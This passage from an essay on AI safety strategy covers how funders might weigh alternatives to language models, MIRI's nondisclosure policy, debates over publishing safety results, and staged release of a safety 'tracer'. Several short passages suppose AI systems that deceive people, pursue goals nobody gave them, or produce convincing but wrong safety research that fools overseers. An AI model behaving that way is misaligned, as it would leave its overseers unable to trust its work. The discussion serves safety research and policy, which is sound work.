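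Critch and Krueger call their method "highly rudimentary" and describe the side effects as possibilities rather than forecasts. They give no weights, so a funder can't tell from their assessments whether the good outweighs the harm. The assessments can still give a funder reasons to change an input. For example, a funder might expect a guardrail to make language models 3 points safer, so that d is −3. But according to the side effect about release, companies might launch stronger agents two months earlier because they trust the guardrail. At 1 point a month, the earlier launch adds 2 points of risk, so rH is only 1 point below r0.

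*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers "X-Risk Sheets" that researchers can use to analyse their own safety papers. It also recommends judging work by whether it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. A project that improves both safety and capabilities may do little for the balance, even if its safety results are real.

### What the formula leaves out

Someone who has spent ten years on a paradigm probably thinks it safer and more likely to succeed than other people do, so their analysis of their own work may be too generous. An inventor who puts *a* at 15% when it is really 5% will calculate that the project lowers risk by 0.03 points when it actually raises risk by 0.09.

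A funder can check for this by asking several teams. If five teams with rival designs each claim a 30% chance of replacing language models, the chances add up to 150%. Only one design can be the replacement, so at least some teams are too optimistic. Better estimates of a would come from people at the companies that would have to switch, and better estimates of rH from an engineer who builds language-model agents and can say how they would use the parts.

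The inputs also depend on one another. A design good enough to replace language models probably has parts that are very useful inside them. Suppose a design is equally likely to be a large advance or a small one. If it is large, it has a 30% chance of replacing language models and a 70% chance of being absorbed into them, and the hybrid adds 5 points of risk. If it is small, it can't replace them, but it has a 30% chance of being absorbed, and the hybrid adds 1 point. The average chance of replacement (a) is then 15%, the average chance of absorption (b) is 50%, and the hybrid adds an average of 3 points, so the formula gives a 0.03-point fall in risk. But calculating each case separately and then averaging the results gives a 0.01-point rise, because absorption is more likely in the case where it adds more risk.

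Other links between the inputs favour the bet. Replacement is more likely if a serious accident leads governments to restrict language models, and such accidents are more likely if language models are dangerous. Suppose r0 is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, and a is 5% when r0 is 10% and 20% when r0 is 30%. If rR is 8% in both cases, the chance of replacement lowers risk by 2.25 percentage points on average, before multiplying by s. Using the averages of a and r0 would give only 1.5 points. A funder should therefore calculate the result for each of a few whole scenarios and average those results, instead of averaging each input first.

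A successful project may also create another company at the frontier. In Gan's model of the race, each company bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, and every new rival gives it more to gain from being early. The chance of catastrophe in the model is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Suppose success has a 20% chance of adding a fourth company that replaces no existing one and shares no parts. If that raised the cumulative hazard in the same proportion as in Gan's model, a 20% risk would become about 23.5%. This would add 0.1 × 0.2 × 3.5, or 0.07 points, to the formula and cancel most of the 0.09-point fall.

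Not every new AI company joins that race, and some may slow it slightly by hiring people away. O'Brien describes Louis Castricato, who left Brown University in his eighth year of studying language models to found Overworld, a world-model company. He thought fundamental research on language models was over. A company like his adds little to the race unless it starts competing for the same customers or sells its models to language-model developers.

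Finally, the formula compares the project with doing nothing, but a funder could spend the money elsewhere. If the same grant would lower r0 by 0.2 points when spent on language-model safety, that is a better use of the money than a project that lowers risk by 0.09 points.

Progress on language-model safety also weakens the case for replacement. If other researchers reduced r0 to 15% and the hybrid still added 3 points, replacement would save only 7 points and the break-even ratio would rise to 3/7. Even the project with a 20% chance of replacement would then raise risk by 0.01 points.

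### Signs that should change the estimate or stop the work

A funder who thinks the chance of replacement is equally likely to be 5% or 20% expects the project to leave risk unchanged on average. If a small experiment could show which figure is right before the main project starts, the funder would pay for the project only if the chance was 20%, and would lower risk by 0.045 points on average. The experiment would have to avoid revealing the useful component.

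These observations should lead to a new estimate:

- A laboratory adopts the useful part and leaves out the safe one. This is the clearest sign of trouble, because b is no longer a guess for that part and is probably higher for the next one.
- An ordinary language model with the new component does as well as the complete design. Companies then have little reason to switch, and a should fall to nearly zero unless a law could make them.
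- The design works just as well with its safety features removed. Developers who borrow from it will probably remove them, so rH should rise.
- Small versions of the design deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them. If rR is no longer below r0, the project has lost its purpose.
- Other teams publish an equivalent component. The harm from absorption would mostly have happened anyway, and continuing is easier to justify.
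- Companies install the safe part in their products and keep it switched on when it slows them down. This is good evidence for a lower rH. An announcement that they plan to install it is much weaker evidence.
- Governments limit the training of more powerful language models, which raises a. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, shouldn't count. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI.

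Stopping the project won't remove a component that a laboratory has already absorbed, so the funder has to decide whether to support the next one. If the team's next result would be a better version of what the laboratory took, the funder should stop paying for it and offer to support the safety part alone. If the next result would make the useful part depend on the safe one, the funder may have more reason to continue than before. The team could also keep the next component to itself, which would lower b but might also lower a.

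The funder should write down the conditions for stopping before the first grant, when nobody has yet spent years on the project. In the example, the rule could be to stop if replacement looks less than a quarter as likely as absorption. Someone with no stake in the paradigm should make that judgement each year before the team gets that year's money. A yearly check would be too slow for a design like the one Byrnes fears, which might go from looking useless to being superintelligent within about two years. Work on the learning part of the brain should halt at the first surprising jump in ability until someone outside the team has looked at it.

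## What to publish, to whom and when

A new paradigm can't replace an existing one if its design stays secret. Companies won't switch to a design they haven't examined, governments can't sensibly require one that independent scientists haven't checked, and a small group usually can't afford to build it at full scale alone. But anyone who can examine a design can also copy parts of it. Pu, Fan and Lian could improve on LLM-JEPA because its inventors had published it. A team working on an alternative therefore has to decide what to reveal, and in what order, long before it knows whether the alternative will succeed.

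### MIRI's policy of nondisclosure

In 2017 MIRI, the organisation behind logical induction, began looking for a new foundation for optimisation that would be transparent and easy to align from the start. This was meant to be an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. In 2018 Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous research.

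Soares explained the policy by comparing two kinds of insight. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. Engineers can use it to work out how large an error could be, but it doesn't make their computers faster. Soares said MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic. Probability theory, by contrast, helped researchers invent later image-recognition programs. If MIRI's results were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up dangerous AI.

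Researchers can't easily tell which kind of insight they have. Soares thought it could take five or ten years to see where an idea leads, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays in publishing. He acknowledged that the worry matters less if existing methods are already close to human-level AI, because a new insight would then have little time to change how developers build it. But he didn't want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI arrived soon.

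He also thought secrecy would help the research itself. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided some ideas because they hadn't worked out whether they were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues and decide later whether to tell anyone else.

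Soares expected the policy to have substantial costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they were.
- Other safety researchers couldn't build on its results as they appeared.
- Visitors and outside scientists would give less useful criticism.
- Donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

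He added that the longer MIRI waited to publish a result, the less time others would have to use it, and the more likely someone was to waste time rediscovering it. He still expected the research to go faster overall.

### What became of the research

The project progressed too slowly. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", and that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't blame the secrecy, but he wasn't sure whether the team had carried the project out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong.

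Lack of money wasn't the problem either. Donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million that year, and it had just received another $563,000, so it skipped its usual winter fundraiser. But MIRI's donors already knew it well, and a new group with no track record might not find anyone willing to fund work they couldn't see.

Outsiders can't tell whether open criticism would have saved the project or ended it sooner. A visitor who spotted a fatal flaw in the first year would have saved MIRI's staff two years of work. Outsiders also can't tell whether the results were ever dangerous enough to hide. We can therefore learn little from MIRI's experience about whether nondisclosure works, except that it isn't enough to make a new paradigm succeed.

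MIRI's public theory has lasted better than its private work. MIRI published infra-Bayesianism, which Demski later listed among the possible routes to an alternative. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee gave the personal view that many ideas from its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory of agents, had become foundational to how other AI researchers discuss agency. An employee is not a neutral source, but nobody outside MIRI could say even that much about the private work.

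In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research and began calling for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Abram Demski, 2024) reports that MIRI eliminated its Agent Foundations team the following year. MIRI now favours candid communication about the dangers of AI, but that doesn't establish what it would do with a dangerous technical result.

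### The case for silence

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, goes further than Soares, arguing that almost any idea about AI could do harm and that safety researchers should share their ideas only in private with colleagues they trust.

The argument against publishing is that it would help unsafe projects more than safe ones. Far more people, with more money, are trying to build a superintelligence of any kind than a safe one. A safe design is also a few changes away from an unsafe one, so a developer who gets an idea slightly wrong, or doesn't care about safety, ends up with something dangerous. And Leake suspects that people who take safety seriously are more likely to have had the necessary ideas already, so they gain less from reading about them.

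Publishing an idea helps safety researchers catch up only if it saves them more time than it saves capabilities researchers. Suppose capabilities researchers need 10 more years to build a superintelligence, and safety researchers need 14 to learn how to make one safe. Publishing an idea that saves each group a year still leaves the safety researchers four years late. If they already knew the idea, publishing it makes them five years late, because only the capabilities researchers save a year.

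Leake warns that drawing attention to an idea can speed up its use even if the idea is already public, because few people notice every public idea that would help them. This matters for alternatives to language models, because a convincing demonstration can lead developers to take up a method from old papers they hadn't read, much as happened with RLHF.

Leake concedes that silence makes safety research harder and that no good system exists for sharing ideas privately. Leake advises anyone without trusted colleagues to keep their ideas to themselves, but someone trying to replace language models can't do that for long.

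### The case for openness

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks secrecy slows safety research more than it slows anyone else. Capabilities researchers share ideas, build on each other's work and find out quickly whether something works. Safety researchers who hide their results lose those advantages, even though they need to catch up. If a general policy of secrecy made their work take 16 years instead of 14, they would be six years late in the example above, which is worse than if everyone had published.

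Millidge also doubts that sharing ideas only within a trusted circle would work. Its members would soon be overloaded with requests to judge whether ideas were dangerous, and they are unlikely to come up with most of the necessary insights themselves. Einstein was working in a patent office when he made his early discoveries, and could hardly have made them if physicists had shared their results only with professors at a few elite universities. Researchers who believe their work is too dangerous to show anyone may overrate it, because nobody else can tell them it doesn't work.

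Other researchers replied that Millidge was describing how people apply a theory, which does take many people, and not how they find one. One of them pointed to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs. Shannon showed that a single number describes how much any channel can carry, whether the message is speech, pictures or Morse code. Before that, most engineers assumed that each kind of message needed its own equipment, so few people knew there was a problem to solve. By contrast, the transistor, also from Bell Labs, was a known goal that several groups were pursuing. A critic doubted that even Shannon's work had made computers useful much sooner.

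Hiding a result gains very little time when rivals are about to reach it, as they might be with a new transistor. Hiding a result like information theory could gain years, but such work also most needs outside criticism, because so few people understand the problem.

Publishing doesn't guarantee criticism, however. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers, largely apart from the rest of science. A frontier developer can copy an idea from a forum post that only sympathisers read, but the neuroscientist or statistician who could find the mistake may never see it.

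### Publishing for AI systems that do safety research

Demski has given a different reason to publish. In early 2025 a colleague worried that future AI systems would read everything safety researchers wrote and might use it against people. Demski replied that language models were already helping to build their successors, and that the greater danger might be a model that produces convincing but wrong safety research. A lab could rely on that research to build a much more powerful system and discover the mistake too late. Publishing work that makes models more reliable could prevent this, even if the work also makes them more capable.

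Demski imagined a method that makes a model use what it knows whenever it is relevant. In his scenario, if the inventor hides the method, two years later a model invents safety measures that fool everyone, and humanity goes extinct soon afterwards. If the inventor publishes it, AI advances faster, but models judge their own safety proposals more realistically.

A critic answered that this ability is the main thing AI still lacks on the way to being dangerous. If so, speeding up the useful research assistant by a day would also bring dangerous AI a day closer, and safety researchers could get the same assistant by waiting six months for developers to build it. Another participant thought some methods might bring the assistant forward by three days for each day they bring dangerous AI forward. If each month of acceleration adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, a method that brings dangerous AI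 forward by two months would have to lower risk by more than 1 point through better safety research to reduce risk overall.

They also disagreed about timing. One participant suggested keeping such methods private until the leading laboratories were only a few months from AI that rapidly improves itself, then giving them the methods. Demski thought that would be too late, because by then experiments would cost more and an outsider's idea would get lost among convincing alternatives.

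In mathematics, events have since supported the critic. Demski complained that models wrote plausible proofs that assumed their conclusions. Developers have largely overcome this with proof checkers, without needing safety researchers to publish anything new. But no checker can confirm that a training method is safe. Demski's argument is stronger for methods that improve a model's judgement on questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. This assumes that the model isn't deliberately deceiving people, which Demski treated as a separate problem.

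### When one publisher decides for everyone

Suppose ten groups independently discover the same dangerous result, and each has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The group that most underestimates the danger therefore decides for all ten, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse.

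If the groups voted instead and published only when at least six agreed, the chance of a mistake would fall to about one in 7,000, as long as they judged independently. Letting any one group veto publication would be too strict. If the result were safe and valuable, and each group had a 10% chance of being too cautious, there would be a 65% chance that at least one group would block it.

Groups that keep results private rarely know who else has the same results, so they can't easily vote on whether to publish. A team can still ask a few outside reviewers to judge the result before publishing it. It can also ask itself why nobody has published such an obvious improvement. Others may have missed it, or tried it and failed, but some may have found it and kept quiet.

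The curse also limits what one group can achieve by staying silent. In the example, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine groups will publish anyway. The tenth group's silence prevents publication in only 39% of cases, although it may delay it in the rest.

### What has changed by 2026

Leading laboratories now reveal less about their methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size, training data or training method. Google still published Titans and Hope, but outsiders often can't tell whether a company already has a method they are thinking of publishing. If it does, publishing may give that company nothing while helping its competitors catch up. Ideas also pass mostly from safety groups to companies, because a company can combine a safety group's public results with its own private ones.

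AI agents also let companies test ideas much faster. An engineer who reads about a new training method may need weeks to write the code and try the likely variations. A company can assign 20 agents to try 20 variations on small models at once, and perhaps know within days which ones work. It still has to wait for large training runs, but wastes fewer of them. A team that publishes the useful part of its design in January and promises the safe part by June can no longer assume developers will need until June to start.

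Keeping a result secret also gives a shorter lead now, because AI agents help other teams find it independently. Faster testing weakens the exception Soares made for short timelines, because an insight may now have time to change how developers build AI even if human-level AI is only a year or two away.

Some companies now release their most capable models to chosen users first. TIME's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes growing restrictions on models with dangerous biology and computer security skills. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a small group of firms so they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. Fortune (2026) notes that the initial firms were all American and reports Bengio's concern about concentrated power. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system for open-weight models, with more openness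 for those that developers have shown to be safe.

A research team could also release its ideas in stages, but it would have less control. Anthropic can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but a team can't take an idea back from the people who have learned it, so each wider release is permanent.

### How LawZero timed its release

In April 2026 Bengio still hadn't published the mathematics behind Scientist AI. He had spent about eight months turning his intuitions into precise conditions for safety, and planned to publish them so that people could decide whether to believe the argument. LawZero released the paper on 2 July. Bengio gave no safety reason for the delay, so the theory may not have been ready. But until the paper came out, companies couldn't evaluate the design because they hadn't seen its central argument.

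LawZero has released its work in a sensible order. It has published the rules meant to keep the Predictor safe, but not yet the agent that companies would want most. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's next releases would include its software for separating claims from facts, and a small guardrail or one made by fine-tuning an open-weight model. These are good to release early, since a developer who takes them may get some safety along with any added capability, but deciding whether to release the agent will be harder.

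According to *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), LawZero's board includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuellar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio said the board would help decide whom to work with, how to share the research and how to stop it becoming "a tool of domination". He is also a member, so the board isn't fully independent.

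The board may also have to choose between two of Bengio's aims. He wants companies to adopt his method, which is a reason to publish it. But he also told 80,000 Hours that a coalition of smaller countries with safer AI would have something to trade in negotiations with more powerful ones. The coalition couldn't trade the method if LawZero had already published it.

### A procedure for each result

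A blanket rule is easy to follow but gets many cases wrong. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* rejects approaches that simply restrict publication, because openness has so many benefits. A team can instead go through four steps for each result:

1. Classify the result. Ask which score would rise if a frontier developer had it tomorrow, and whether it works without the safety component. If no score would rise, now or in any likely follow-up, the result is like interval arithmetic and the team can publish it. If one would, or if nobody can tell, continue.
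2. Decide which part to release first. This should normally be the safety component, or a test that shows why developers need it. The useful part should come out at the same time or later, preferably in a form that works badly without the safety component.
3. Choose the smallest audience that can do what the release is for. Two or three outside experts can look for mistakes. Persuading a company to build the whole system takes more people, and getting a law passed eventually takes a public argument.
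4. Set a review date, and list the events that would bring it forward, such as another team publishing something similar. Three months is reasonable while research is moving this fast. If the reviewers can't agree on that date, they should set another one within three months instead of letting the result stay private by neglect.

The team shouldn't do the classifying alone. *What just happened?* argues that people at AI companies have deceived themselves and others about whether their work advances safety more than capabilities, because the distinction is so hard to draw. A researcher who wants a publication is tempted to do the same, while one who wants to feel important may instead hide something harmless. The team can deposit a sealed, dated copy with a third party so that its members can later prove they found the result first, which makes waiting to publish less harmful to their careers.

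### An algorithm that learns from far less data

Suppose a team working on brain-like learning invents an algorithm that needs a hundredth of the data language models need. The team also wants to build a safety component called a tracer. Whenever the system learned a new behaviour, the tracer would list the examples that caused it, so that a person could reject the behaviour before the system used it.

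An outside engineer privately adds the algorithm to a small language model. The model's scores rise sharply with or without the tracer, so capabilities developers would find the algorithm useful and could easily leave out the tracer, which is meant to make it safe. The team's next step should depend on whether the tracer works yet.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose another team has a 50% chance of publishing an equivalent algorithm without a tracer in the next six months. If the team with the tracer publishes first, the algorithm becomes available about eight months earlier, which adds 2 percentage points of risk at 0.25 points a month. The tracer lowers risk by 6 points if it comes with the first version developers use, but by only 1 point if they have already built products without it.

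| Is the tracer ready? | What the team does | Change in risk, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Publishes both now | −4 |
| Yes | Waits six months, then publishes both | −2.5 |
| No, it needs six months | Publishes the algorithm now and the tracer later | +1 |
| No, it needs six months | Waits, then publishes both | −2.5 |

Waiting gives an average of −2.5 because there is an even chance of getting the full benefit (−4) or of another team publishing first (−1).

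If the tracer is ready, the team should publish it and the algorithm soon. Before publishing, it should give the reviewers a few weeks to try removing the tracer, then change the algorithm to learn from the tracer's records, so that a developer who removes the tracer loses some of the speed. If that change proves impossible and most developers would remove the tracer, its benefit might fall from 6 points to 2, and publishing both would leave risk unchanged. The team would then do better to keep the algorithm private and release the tracer when someone else publishes an equivalent algorithm, which lowers risk by 1 point.

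If the tracer isn't ready, the team should keep the algorithm private and focus on finishing the tracer. It shouldn't announce the hundredfold improvement either, because other teams would have a better idea of where to look if they knew it was possible. It can still publish a test, using ordinary language models, of how well any system traces a behaviour to the examples that produced it. That would attract other researchers to the safety problem without revealing the algorithm.

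At the three-month review, the outside experts should check how much of the tracer works and whether other teams are getting close. If another team publishes before then, this team should release the working parts of the tracer the same day, while developers are still deciding how to build the algorithm into their products. If the tracer proves impossible, the team should stop improving the algorithm and tell its funder why it has nothing to publish.
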